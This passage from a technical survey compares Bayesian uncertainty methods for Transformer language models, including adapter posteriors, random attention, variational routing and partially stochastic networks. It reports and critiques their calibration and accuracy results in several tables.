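In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin and colleagues make both $A$ and $B$ random, but generate each from its own much smaller random matrix $U$, which is 9 × 9 in most tests. A normalizing flow, a learned invertible function, first transforms the Gaussian distribution of $U$ into a more flexible one. Two learned projections then expand $U$ into the adapter matrix, with a little Gaussian noise added. The construction comes from sparse Gaussian processes, which summarize many random values by a few representative ones. On OpenBookQA, the flow raised accuracy from 79.0% to 81.6% but barely changed the ECE, which went from 5.8 to 5.7.

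The method adds 0.42 million parameters to the adapters' 4.48 million and takes 1.23 times as long to train. A user can merge the mean weights into the model and predict at the original speed, or average predictions over several draws of the weights. Averaging two draws took 1.5 times as long as an ordinary prediction, and averaging four took 2.8 times as long.

On small Winogrande, Bayesian-LoRA had an accuracy of 70.9% and an ECE of 4.9, compared with 69.1% and 9.4 for BLoB. The comparison is not quite even, because Lin and colleagues trained with label smoothing, which teaches a model to leave some probability for wrong answers and so itself reduces overconfidence. Their BLoB figures are identical to those Wang and colleagues published, so the BLoB runs probably had no label smoothing, and they stopped after a fixed 5,000 steps instead of at the best validation NLL. Bayesian-LoRA's NLL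 on this task was 0.79, worse than BLoB's 0.63 and worse than guessing. The combination of low ECE and high NLL suggests that some very confident mistakes remained.

The tests on larger models used MATH, a set of competition problems for which the model writes out its reasoning. On Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary fine-tuning had an NLL of 2.17, an ECE of 12.2 and an accuracy of 49.8%. Bayesian-LoRA reached 0.51, 5.8 and 51.1%, ahead of Laplace (0.81, 7.1 and 49.8%) and BLoB (1.21, 8.4 and 47.2%). On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, Bayesian-LoRA lowered the NLL from 1.10 to 0.72 and the ECE from 9.0 to 6.3, with accuracy unchanged. These results are valuable because they concern written reasoning, whereas most of the other evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

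### The methods side by side

The parameter counts in this table are for Llama 2 7B with rank-8 adapters on the query, value and output matrices, except that Lin and colleagues put the Bayesian-LoRA adapters on the query, key and output matrices.

| Method | What is random | Extra parameters | Extra training | Extra data pass | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | $A$ and $B$ | none trained, about 5 million curvature values stored | none | one, with gradients | linearized network |
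| BLoB | $A$ | 2.1 million | about 11% more time | none | mean weights or ten draws |
| IVON-LoRA | $A$ and $B$ | none trained, one variance stored per adapter weight | under 1% more time per step | none | mean weights or ten draws |
| ScalaBL | eight numbers per adapted matrix | 1,040 | variances learned during fine-tuning | none | ten draws |
| Projected subspaces | the small matrix $R$ | none beyond $R$ and its covariance | none with Laplace | one with Laplace | several draws |
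| Training-Free Bayesianization | $A$, after a rotation | one noise scale | none | several, without gradients | ten draws |
| Bayesian-LoRA | $A$ and $B$, through small matrices | 0.42 million | about 23% more time | none | mean weights or two to four draws |

Newer variants change the kind of noise. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses random on-off masks and averages over ten of them. In *BaLoRA* (2026), the noise on one adapter matrix depends on the size of each weight and on the input. A posterior over weights is fixed once the training data are known and can't depend on the input, so BaLoRA's noise is better understood as a learned model of output uncertainty.

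### Six tasks on Llama-3.2-3B

Cong and colleagues compared several of the methods on one model, Llama-3.2-3B, with five runs on each of the six question sets. The table gives the averages over the sets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA, K-FAC | 79.2% | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| Laplace-LoRA, diagonal | 76.4% | 19.9 | 0.69 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 10.9 | 0.65 |
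| BLoB, ten draws | 78.4% | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean weights | 80.8% | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, ten draws | 80.7% | 10.1 | 0.65 |

Cong's team includes developers of IVON, so they were testing their own method, as most teams in this field do. IVON-LoRA was the most accurate method in their results. They describe its calibration as comparable to that of the other Bayesian methods, which is generous, because BLoB with ten draws had about half its ECE, and both BLoB and Laplace-LoRA with K-FAC had a lower NLL.

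IVON-LoRA's mean weights alone were as accurate as averaging over the posterior, so averaging does not explain its accuracy gain. Training with noise probably acted as regularization. The two largest gains, 3.2 points on ARC-Challenge and 2.2 on small Winogrande, came on the sets with the fewest training examples, where overfitting is worst. On BoolQ, IVON-LoRA was 0.8 points less accurate than AdamW. With the mean weights, IVON-LoRA and BLoB also improved calibration without any extra computation at prediction time.

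Diagonal Laplace reached only 61.8% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, against 72.5% for AdamW. IVON-LoRA also treats the weights as independent but did not have a similar drop in accuracy, so independence alone can't be the cause. The difference may come from how the two methods choose their variances, or from the fact that IVON trains the means together with the noise.

Published results for Laplace-LoRA with K-FAC vary widely. On ARC-Easy, the original team reduced the ECE from 13.4 to 5.4. Wang and colleagues got 33.3 with the same model, Cong and colleagues got 15.1 on Llama-3.2-3B, and Samplawski and colleagues got 33.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. These last three ECEs were all worse than those of ordinary fine-tuning. The Qwen model's accuracy was 95.3%, so overconfidence could account for at most 4.7 points of its ECE. The rest must be underconfidence, which means the model's average confidence was at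 most about 71%. Its posterior was much too wide, most likely because the data determine only a few directions and the prior sets the width of all the others.

### What an adapter posterior describes

An adapter posterior describes only which corrections to a given pretrained model are plausible after seeing the fine-tuning set. It treats the pretrained weights as known exactly. The case for this is that trillions of tokens shaped those weights, while a few hundred or a few thousand examples shaped the adapter. On small Winogrande, the adapter has about 7,000 weights for each training example, so it is reasonable to look for most of the new uncertainty there.

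The form of the adapter also limits how draws can disagree. In BLoB, every draw changes a layer's output only along the eight directions that $B$ spans, out of 4,096. In ScalaBL, a draw can only strengthen or weaken eight corrections that training found. Differences between draws therefore show how uncertain the model is about applying its knowledge to the new task. If the pretrained model learned a false fact about a drug, and the fine-tuning examples don't cover it, the draws will mostly repeat the error, and their agreement will make the model look confident.

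This limit is easier to overlook with more fine-tuning data, because the adapter posterior narrows and its samples eventually agree on nearly every question, including questions about subjects that the pretraining data barely covered.

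## The case for changing the architecture and training again

Models sampled from an adapter posterior all share one backbone, so they tend to repeat its mistakes. Some researchers conclude that a Transformer should represent uncertainty from the start. They make part of its computation random during training, so that the model learns the amount of randomness from the data and the other layers adapt to it. B-Trans instead adds noise to an already trained model. The noise level is set by hand, and the layers never adapt to it.

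Cinquin and colleagues blame the failure of their weight posteriors on the complicated route from weights to predictions. Noise in a query matrix passes through a product with the keys, a softmax and every later layer, so a simple prior on the weights can imply an odd prior on the predictions. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, make the same argument about the routing component of large models, and recommend putting the distribution on the routing decision instead of the weights behind it. Most of the designs below follow this advice to some degree. They put a distribution on the weights of a few layers, the dropout masks, the attention weights, the hidden units, the choice of experts, or a pair of thin matrices that replace each weight matrix.

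### Random weights in a few layers

Xue, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Transformer Language Models for Speech Recognition*, made the smallest change. Their language model helps a speech recognizer choose between candidate transcripts. It has six blocks, a width of 512 and an inner feed-forward width of 4,096, and it learned from 34 million words of transcribed conversation. In the chosen layers, each weight is $\mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$, as in Bayes by Backprop, with one draw per training step. The prior has a variance of 1 and is centred on the weights $\mu_j^0$ of an ordinarily trained Transformer instead of on zero, so the objective is

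$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(D \mid w)\big] + \sum_j \frac12\Big[\sigma_j^2 + (\mu_j - \mu_j^0)^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\Big].$$

Making one feed-forward block random adds 4.2 million standard deviations to the roughly 31 million weights in the six blocks. Making only the lowest block random lowered perplexity from 41.5 to 40.7, but perplexity rose to 42.5 with three random blocks, 54.2 with five and 74.5 with all six. Making either the attention matrices in the lowest block or the embeddings random gave 41.0.

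Xue and colleagues suggest that the higher blocks are more deterministic than the lowest one. Another possible explanation is the amount of data. With one random block there are eight training words per random weight, but with six there are fewer than one and a half, and the divergence from the prior grows with every random weight.

At test time the model runs once with its mean weights, so it does not average over sampled weights and gives no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The gain therefore comes from regularization. The largest reductions in word error rate, up to 0.5 percentage points, came from also mixing in the ordinary Transformer's predictions. Mixing two networks usually helps by itself, and the baseline used only one.

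The design also depends on earlier ordinary training. To adapt the model to 167,000 words of speech from elderly people, the team fine-tuned an ordinary Transformer on those words, centred the prior on its weights, then trained on the same words again. The error rate fell from 30.25% to 29.88%, but this procedure counts the data twice, and Cinquin and colleagues say that using such priors is not strictly Bayesian.

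### Dropout masks

Sankararaman, Wang and Fang (2022), in *BayesFormer*, asked where a Transformer should apply dropout if each mask of zeros is to count as a draw from a posterior. Their variational family gives each row of a weight matrix a mixture of two narrow Gaussians:

$$W_i \sim p\,\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) + (1-p)\,\mathcal{N}(M_i, \sigma^2 I).$$

With probability $p$ the row is close to zero, and otherwise it is close to the learned values $M_i$. For this family, the variational objective reduces approximately to the ordinary loss plus weight decay on $M$. The method therefore adds no parameters and changes only the placement of the masks:

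1. Drop some tokens and some positions before the model looks up their vectors.
2. In every attention head, apply three independent masks to the inputs of the query, key and value matrices.
3. Leave out the usual dropout on the attention weights.
4. Apply another mask to the input of the feed-forward block.

For *BayesFormer*, Sankararaman and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a text-understanding model with about 125 million weights, from scratch on 16 GB of Wikipedia and books, once with ordinary dropout and once with their own version. They then fine-tuned both models on eight standard language tasks. Their dropout raised the average score from 84.6 to 85.0 and improved six of the tasks. The gains were larger after pretraining on Wikipedia alone. For instance, the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical rose from 21.3 to 32.1. In German-to-English translation with a model of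 34.5 million weights, the standard BLEU score rose from 34.5 to 34.8.

Only one experiment tested the uncertainty estimates. The team fine-tuned the model on a tenth of the grammar data, ran it 11 times on each remaining sentence, and chose to label the sentences on which the runs disagreed most. When they could label only a few sentences, BayesFormer beat both ordinary dropout and random selection by more than four points. The BayesFormer and ordinary-dropout models started from the same pretrained checkpoint, which suggests that existing weights work with the new masks. The survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) presents the method as a way to estimate predictive variance without training several models.

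The dropout estimate has a basic flaw, because the user sets $p$ in advance. A weight with learned value 1 and $p = 0.1$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 regardless of how much data the network was trained on. Concrete dropout avoids this by learning $p$.

### Attention weights

In ordinary attention, position $i$ compares its query with the key of every position $j$ to get a score $\Phi_{ij}$. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the value vectors. If the attention weights are random but still positive and sum to one, the output is still an average of the value vectors, so it stays within their range. Gaussian noise on a weight matrix can move the output arbitrarily far.

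*Bayesian Attention Modules* (2020) draws a positive number for each pair of positions and normalizes:

$$S_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Lognormal}\big(\Phi_{ij} - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2},\ \sigma^2\big), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\sum_k S_{ik}} .$$

This amounts to adding Gaussian noise to the scores before the softmax. The mean of $S_{ij}$ is $e^{\Phi_{ij}}$, so the method becomes ordinary attention as $\sigma$ goes to zero, and a user can load pretrained weights unchanged. In this version $\sigma$ is a single number set by hand. *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (2021) instead adds lightweight linear layers that compute gamma and Weibull distributions for the unnormalized weights, and it links the layers in a hierarchy. According to Cinquin and colleagues, the 2020 method was tested on language models only by fine-tuning pretrained ones.

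### Dirichlet attention step by step

Cinquin and colleagues wanted a distribution that produces attention weights directly. The Dirichlet distribution does this, because each draw from it is a list of positive numbers that sum to one. For each position $i$, the method works as follows.

1. Compute the ordinary attention weights $A_i$ with the softmax.
2. Multiply them by a learned sharpness $a$ to get $\alpha_k = a A_{ik}$.
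3. Draw $X_k \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(\alpha_k, 1)$ for every position $k$.
4. Divide each $X_k$ by their sum and use the results as the attention weights.

The average of the draws is $A_i$, and the variance of each weight is $A_{ik}(1 - A_{ik})/(a+1)$. For example, if a token's attention weights over three positions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first weight has a standard deviation of 0.14 at a sharpness of 9 and 0.05 at a sharpness of 99. The basic version adds only the sharpness to the network, and a second version makes the sharpness depend on the input.

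Training needs the gradient of a random draw with respect to $\alpha$. A Gaussian draw is $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$, which is easy to differentiate, but a gamma draw has no such formula. The solution keeps the draw's rank within its distribution fixed. If $F(z \mid \alpha)$ is the probability of a value below $z$ and $q_\alpha(z)$ is the density, then holding $F$ constant while $\alpha$ changes gives

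$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \alpha} = -\frac{\partial F(z \mid \alpha) / \partial \alpha}{q_\alpha(z)} .$$

For example, an exponential distribution with mean $m$ has $F = 1 - e^{-z/m}$, so the formula gives $\partial z/\partial m = z/m$. If the mean is 2 and the draw is 3, raising the mean by 0.1 raises the draw by 0.15.

The training objective is the expected loss plus a divergence for every row of attention weights. The prior is a set of gamma distributions whose parameters $\hat\alpha_k$ are also proportional to $A_{ik}$. With $\psi$ for the derivative of $\log\Gamma$, the divergence has an exact formula:

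$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_k \Big[\log\Gamma(\hat\alpha_k) - \log\Gamma(\alpha_k) + (\alpha_k - \hat\alpha_k)\,\psi(\alpha_k)\Big].$$

The prior follows the network's own attention, so the divergence is zero whenever the two sharpness values agree, wherever the network attends. The query and key matrices have no prior. This design avoids the weight-space problem in which the divergence pushes the network away from the data, but it also gives up any prior belief about what the network should compute. When Cinquin's team drew random attention weights from the prior, untrained networks gave undecided predictions on MNIST, with entropies close to the ideal 2.3.

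The team used the same small networks, with one or two blocks, on which the weight posteriors had failed, and trained them from scratch. "Gaussian attention" in the table adds learned Gaussian noise to the scores.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST NLL | MNIST ECE | Tagging accuracy | Tagging ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.979 | 0.074 | 0.022 | 0.971 | 0.030 |
| Gaussian attention | 0.979 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.969 | 0.027 |
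| Dirichlet attention | 0.974 | 0.105 | 0.031 | 0.968 | 0.029 |
| Dirichlet attention, input-dependent sharpness | 0.977 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.969 | 0.028 |

Dirichlet attention avoided the collapse to guessing, but it was not better than ordinary training. Its NLL on MNIST was worse than a single ordinary network's and slightly better than the 30-network ensemble's, and the order was the same on tagging. The simpler Gaussian noise did as well as Dirichlet attention or better on nearly every score in the table.

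The best-looking results come from the synthetic time series, but one of them is too good to be valid. On the simpler series, Dirichlet attention had an average log-likelihood of −22.0 per sequence, compared with −26.2 for ordinary training. Each of the 24 values in a sequence includes independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.5, so even predictions from the exact rule would average about $-24 \times \tfrac12 \log(2\pi e \times 0.5) \approx -25.7$. Chance could move the average over 80 test sequences by about 0.4, far less than the gap of almost 4. Either the evaluation has an error, or later values influenced the predictions through the attention weights. The squared error of the predicted variances was also about 30 times that of the ordinary network. On the harder series, the log-likelihood improved from −26.6 to −24.8, while the mean squared error was slightly worse (1.19 against 1.17).

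### Hidden units

Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, leaves attention alone and replaces the feed-forward block. Each unit computes a small Gaussian distribution from its input $x$ and a memory $h$ of its recent state, draws a value from it, and decodes that value into an activation:

$$z = \mu_q(x,h) + \sigma_q(x,h)\,\epsilon, \qquad y = g(z).$$

The unit also learns a prior $p(z \mid h)$ that predicts its next state from its recent ones. The training objective adds three terms to the next-token loss: the divergence between each unit's distribution and its prior, a penalty that keeps the average squared mean of $z$ near a target value, and a term for the prior's predictions. Without the penalty, units tend to stop responding to their noise or become unstable. Every unit needs extra outputs for the means and standard deviations of both distributions.

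Ruffenach compared three-layer models on about 20,000 writing prompts and stories. The variational model reached a perplexity of 105, against 119 for a matched ordinary model, and predicted the next token correctly 24.0% of the time, against 22.6%. The ordinary model performed best after three passes over the data and then overfitted, while the variational model was still improving after five. The variational model was less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.051 against 0.035.

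Ruffenach (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, using 1% of the same collection, a context of 24 tokens and frozen word embeddings from GPT-2. The variational model again had lower perplexity (229 against 271), but this time it also had lower ECE (0.033 against 0.079). These models are so small and trained on so little data that almost any good regularizer would help them. The two comparisons also disagree on ECE, so the effect on calibration remains unclear.

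Most of the random units were also inactive. In the larger comparison, the divergence was 0.19 in the first layer and about 0.00001 in the other two, so the units in those two layers nearly matched their priors and carried almost no information about the input. Trippe and Turner found the same tendency to switch units off in weight posteriors. The new block cannot use an existing model's pretrained feed-forward matrices, so a developer could reuse only the attention and embedding weights.

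### Expert selection

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li and Wicker note that every open model in the top fifty of a popular leaderboard used this design. The router multiplies the token's vector $u$ by a matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert, applies a softmax, and picks the $K$ experts with the highest scores. In a Granite model with 3.3 billion weights, the router picks 8 of 40 experts. Very small changes to the input can change which experts it picks.

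Li and Wicker make the scores random and leave the weights fixed:

$$l = u W_r + \Delta\mu(u) + L(u)\,\epsilon .$$

A small added network computes the correction $\Delta\mu(u)$ and the triangular matrix $L(u)$, which gives the scores a full covariance $LL^\top$. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the original scores with unit variance. Training minimizes the task loss plus a small multiple $\beta$ of the divergence

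$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\Big(\|\Delta\mu\|^2 + \|L\|_F^2 - 2\textstyle\sum_i \log L_{ii} - n\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of experts and $\|L\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $L$. At prediction time, the router draws 35 sets of scores, averages their softmax outputs and then picks the top $K$ experts. Each token still passes through only $K$ experts, so the model runs once.

A full covariance over the scores is practical because there are only 40 of them, which gives 820 distinct entries. The Granite router matrix has $1{,}536 \times 40 = 61{,}440$ weights, so a full covariance over those would have 3.8 billion entries. Putting the new networks in ten layers adds 9.2 million parameters and about 1% more arithmetic.

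A variant learns one temperature per token, divides the scores by it and draws the experts at random. It needs even less compute, but training can make the temperature collapse.

For each task, the team first fine-tuned the whole model with LoRA adapters. They then froze everything and trained only the added networks. The table shows the results for the full-covariance version on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

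| Model | Total weights | Ordinary router: accuracy | NLL | ECE | Variational router: accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 3.3 billion | 74.6% | 1.38 | 0.252 | 74.0% | 0.65 | 0.015 |
| Qwen1.5 | 14.3 billion | 80.4% | 1.37 | 0.127 | 80.2% | 0.69 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek | 16.4 billion | 80.2% | 1.12 | 0.168 | 80.0% | 0.45 | 0.054 |

These are large gains in calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but much simpler noise achieved most of them. Dropout in the Granite router gave the same NLL of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.037. The study's temperature baseline applied a fixed temperature to the router, so it does not show how ordinary temperature scaling of the answers would compare.

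The variance of the random scores also helped to recognize unfamiliar questions. When a model trained on OpenBookQA was used to distinguish that set's questions from those of other sets, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.749 with this variance and 0.652 with the ordinary router's entropy. The gain was large for medical questions (0.844 against 0.679) and absent for easy science questions (0.609 against 0.612), which resemble the training set.

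Preliminary tests showed that random routing hurt accuracy in the first two layers but improved calibration in later ones. Xue and colleagues found that random weights worked best in the lowest block. The best layers to make random therefore seem to depend on whether the routing or the weights are random.

### Low-rank weight matrices

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* keeps the uncertainty in the weights but reduces the number of random values. It writes every weight matrix as $W = AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ have only $r$ columns and all their entries are independent Gaussians. Unlike LoRA, it does not add this product to a frozen matrix. Every weight matrix sampled from the posterior therefore has rank at most $r$, and weights that share a row of $A$ or $B$ vary together. The objective is the usual expected loss plus a scaled divergence, which splits into one part for $A$ and one for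 $B$.

At rank $r$, an $m \times n$ matrix needs $2r(m+n)$ parameters, while a mean-field posterior needs $2mn$. The Transformer in the experiments had four layers, a width of 256 and a rank of 16. It started from random weights and learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative from 67,349 examples.

| Method | Parameters | Accuracy | NLL | Detecting news articles (area under ROC curve) |
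|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.9 million | 81.2% | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| Ensemble of five | 49.6 million | 82.5% | 0.434 | 0.657 |
| Mean-field, all weights | 19.8 million | 75.2% | 0.552 | 0.622 |
| Low-rank posterior | 1.5 million | 80.6% | 0.527 | 0.640 |

The detection score uses the disagreement between draws, so the ordinary network scores exactly 0.5. The low-rank posterior recovered most of the accuracy that mean-field inference lost. The earlier analysis of the divergence term suggests this is because the low-rank posterior had 11 random weights per training example, while mean-field inference had about 147. The low-rank posterior's NLL was still worse than that of ordinary training.

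Two of the savings have other causes. The word embeddings hold most of this small network's weights, and they compress well. The experiment has no baseline of an ordinary network with the same low-rank matrices, which would also be small, so it can't separate the effect of the rank from the effect of the posterior. Training took 8 minutes against 23 for the mean-field version, but the gap was much smaller in a controlled test, where an epoch took 5.9 seconds against 6.5.

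A developer can initialize $A$ and $B$ from a pretrained matrix by keeping its $r$ strongest directions, but this discards the rest of the matrix. In the film-review test, this gave 80.0% accuracy, no better than random initialization. The method's error bound grows with the strength of the discarded directions, so the error could be much larger for a model whose matrices use most of their directions.

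### Random per token or random per model

Weight posteriors and random activations respond differently to more data. A weight posterior pays its divergence once for the whole data set. If $z_i$ stands for the random attention weights, hidden units or router scores used on example $i$, the objective instead becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q(z_i \mid x_i)}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, z_i)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_i \mid x_i)\,\|\,p(z_i \mid x_i)\big]\Big),$$

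and the network pays a new divergence for every example. This removes the imbalance that ruined wide mean-field networks, because a divergence that grows with the data can't outweigh them merely because there are few examples.

It also changes what the randomness means. In the earlier example of a weight with curvature 4 and a prior variance of 1, the posterior's standard deviation was 0.05 after 100 examples and 0.005 after 10,000. A hidden unit with the same curvature and prior variance has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4+1} \approx 0.45$ in both cases. This spread measures how much noise the network tolerates on an input, and it does not shrink with more training data. Ruffenach measured how much the draws disagreed and treated this as epistemic uncertainty, but even unlimited training data would not remove such disagreement.

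The spread can still vary usefully between inputs, as the router scores did for medical questions. But a network computes that spread, and like any other network, it has to extrapolate on inputs unlike its training data. A posterior over weights is wider in directions that the training data don't constrain, even if no training example resembles the new input.

Random activations can also miss errors in the weights that produce them. Dirichlet attention gives an attention weight near 1 almost no variance. If a token attends to the wrong position with weight 0.99, a sharpness of 9 gives that weight a standard deviation of only 0.03, and the draws repeat the mistake. Random routing can show uncertainty about which experts to use, but the experts' own weights are fixed, so it cannot reveal an error that they all share.

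The number of learned parameters falls sharply, but the number of random values may not. In Llama 2 7B, a text of 4,096 tokens has about 8.6 billion attention weights across 32 layers with 32 heads each, more than the model's 6.74 billion weights. Averaging predictions also still requires a separate pass through the layers above the first random one, and a separate attention cache for those layers, for each prediction. Variational routing avoids this by averaging inside the router, but it produces only one prediction, so there is no set of predictions to compare.

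### Sizes tested and training from scratch

| Design | Largest network | Training | Use of pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights in one block | six blocks, width 512 | ordinary training, then Bayesian training | centre of the prior |
| BayesFormer | about 125 million weights | from scratch | can load them all |
| Dirichlet attention | two blocks, width 32 | from scratch | could load them all |
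| Variational neurons | three layers, width 1,024 | from scratch, on frozen embeddings | none for the feed-forward blocks |
| Variational routing | 16.4 billion weights | LoRA fine-tuning, then only the added networks | keeps them all |
| Low-rank random matrices | four layers, width 256 | from scratch | can start from their strongest directions |

The evidence that a network does better if it learns with its uncertainty from the start comes from models of at most 125 million weights. Variational routing is the only design tested above a billion weights, and it kept the pretrained model and trained small additions. Its results support changing the architecture, but they don't show whether training again helps.

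The comparisons mostly test whether noise improves predictions. BayesFormer, variational neurons and random weights in one block all predicted better than their baselines, and in each case the ordinary model overfitted or had little data, which is when regularization helps most. There is little evidence that the designs trained from scratch improve calibration. Dirichlet attention gave mixed results, variational neurons improved ECE in one study and worsened it in another, and the low-rank posterior had a worse NLL than ordinary training.

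A developer willing to pretrain again could also use IVON, which learns a variance for every weight without new layers. The GPT-2 model trained with IVON had 773 million weights, about six times as many as the largest redesigned network trained from scratch.

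## What is lost by keeping a pretrained model

A developer with a finished language model can fit a posterior to its last layer or its adapters, or pretrain it again with IVON to get a variance for every weight. The first two options take less compute, and they are attractive if a posterior over part of a network can substitute for a posterior over all of it.

### Four kinds of compatibility

Keeping the pretrained model saves work. The published weights load unchanged, existing serving software and quantized weights still work, and nobody needs the original training data or has to repeat the pretraining run.

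Quantization rounds each weight to a few bits. At 4 bits, Llama 2 7B takes 3.4 GB instead of 13.5 GB, but the rounding can erase the differences between draws from a weight posterior. If 16 evenly spaced levels cover the range from −0.08 to 0.08, neighbouring levels are about 0.011 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, IVON's starting value in the Olmo experiments, would almost never move a rounded weight to the next level, so every draw would round back to nearly the same model. Adapters avoid this problem because they can stay at higher precision beside the rounded matrix.

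Users can also merge an adapter's mean into the pretrained weights, as *BaLoRA* allows, but the merged model returns a single prediction, so users can no longer measure the disagreement between draws.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes the need for training data as a severe limitation of Laplace methods, though similar text can be used to estimate the average curvature.

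| Method | Published weights load | Serving software and quantized weights | Pretraining data | Pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior on adapters | yes | each draw runs as an ordinary adapter, quantized weights work | not needed | none |
| Noise on normalization outputs | yes | small code change, quantized weights work | not needed | none |
| Laplace on the last layer | yes | extra code at the output, the other layers can stay quantized | similar text | none |
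| Laplace on all weights | yes | standard software, but rounding can erase the noise | similar text | none |
| Random expert selection | yes | new router code | not needed | none |
| Random attention weights or dropout masks | yes | new code in every layer | not needed for fine-tuning | optional |
| Pretraining posterior as a prior | yes, then fine-tuning changes them | standard software | needed once, to fit the prior | some extra training |
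| IVON from the first step | no | standard software for the mean weights | needed | full |
| New random layers | mostly no | new code | needed | full |

The methods rank differently in the serving column than in the other columns. A model pretrained with IVON has an ordinary architecture, so existing software can run it once training ends. Random attention keeps the pretrained weights but needs new attention code, which has to match the speed of heavily optimized software.

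### How many weights have to be random

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that a posterior over every weight is unnecessary. They prove that a wide enough fully connected network that predicts $n$ numbers can approximate any continuous distribution of outputs given the input, even if its weights are fixed and its only random parameters are $n$ biases (constants that units add to their inputs).

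1. For any such distribution, some fixed function $g(\eta, x)$ turns the input $x$ and independent Gaussian noise $\eta$ into a draw from it. For a Gaussian with mean $x$ and standard deviation 2, $g = x + 2\eta$.
2. If a hidden layer carries both $x$ and $\eta$ intact, the layers above it can approximate $g$, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function.

The function $g$ must be continuous, and the noise must enter before the last layer. If the right prediction is close to +1 half the time and close to −1 the other half, one random bias is enough, because later layers can pass it through a steep S-curve that sends most values close to +1 or −1. Gaussian weights in the last layer alone can only produce a bell curve centred on 0. The network also needs enough units without noise to carry the input, so the theorem does not cover the standard Bayesian network, where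 every weight is random.

The theorem has little bearing on language models, however. Next-token prediction is classification, and Sharma and colleagues point out that a classifier can represent any distribution over its classes without random weights, because it outputs the probabilities directly. The noise in the theorem can also have a fixed width that does not shrink with more data. It therefore represents randomness in the outputs, whereas a posterior represents the uncertainty about the weights that remains given the data.

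Sharma et al. also question whether anyone can compute the full posterior that a partial one supposedly falls short of. They examined weight samples for an image classifier, which another group had drawn in three separate chains using 512 TPUs. All three chains gave the same prediction on 90% of ordinary test images, but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of corrupted image. Resampled versions of a single chain agreed on more than 94%, so the three chains had probably explored different parts of the posterior.

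The experiments used four ways of approximating the posterior and eight data sets. The table shows mean-field variational inference on a large image classifier.

| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% | 0.187 | 79.33% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.69% | 0.214 | 77.68% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 79.49% | 0.861 |
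| Output layer | 95.60% | 0.189 | 78.92% | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 95.59% | 0.168 | 79.00% | 0.834 |

Every partly random network beat the fully random one, but only the network in the last row clearly beat ordinary training, and only in NLL. Mean-field inference often fails when it covers many weights, so part of the advantage of partly random networks may come from applying it to fewer weights. The non-random weights were also trained together with the random ones, which a developer with a finished model cannot reproduce.

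The Laplace experiment is closer to that developer's situation, because ordinary training came first. A K-FAC posterior on only the input and output layers had a slightly better NLL than one on all layers, with 900 times fewer random weights. With SWAG, a posterior on the input layer and first block also did better than one on all layers. The best layers differed by method, so a developer can't tell from these experiments which weights to make random.

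*Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) notes that, besides saving memory, fixing a layer's weights removes many of the posterior's duplicate peaks, because swapping two hidden units below the fixed weights then changes the output.

Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, use the prior to learn which weights should be random. They adjust the prior's standard deviation for each weight until the untrained network's predictions resemble those of a chosen Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, while a penalty pushes many of the standard deviations to zero. Weights whose standard deviation reaches zero are no longer random but can still be trained. They then run a quick check of whether the network can still represent any continuous output distribution. The check requires at least as many random first-layer biases as outputs,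 and at least as many noise-free first-layer units as inputs.

On small regression benchmarks, the method matched a network with all weights random while keeping about half of its own weights deterministic. On a target with two peaks, distributing the same prior standard deviations across the layers at random was up to a hundred times worse. This is a concern for adapter posteriors, where the random weights are chosen for convenience, although the result comes from networks of roughly 11,000 weights.

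### Uncertainty in the earlier layers

A sum over layers shows when a last-layer posterior is good enough. If a Laplace posterior ignores correlations between layers, as K-FAC does, the linearized variance of an output is

$$V(x) = \sum_{l} J_l(x)\, P_l^{-1} J_l(x)^\top ,$$

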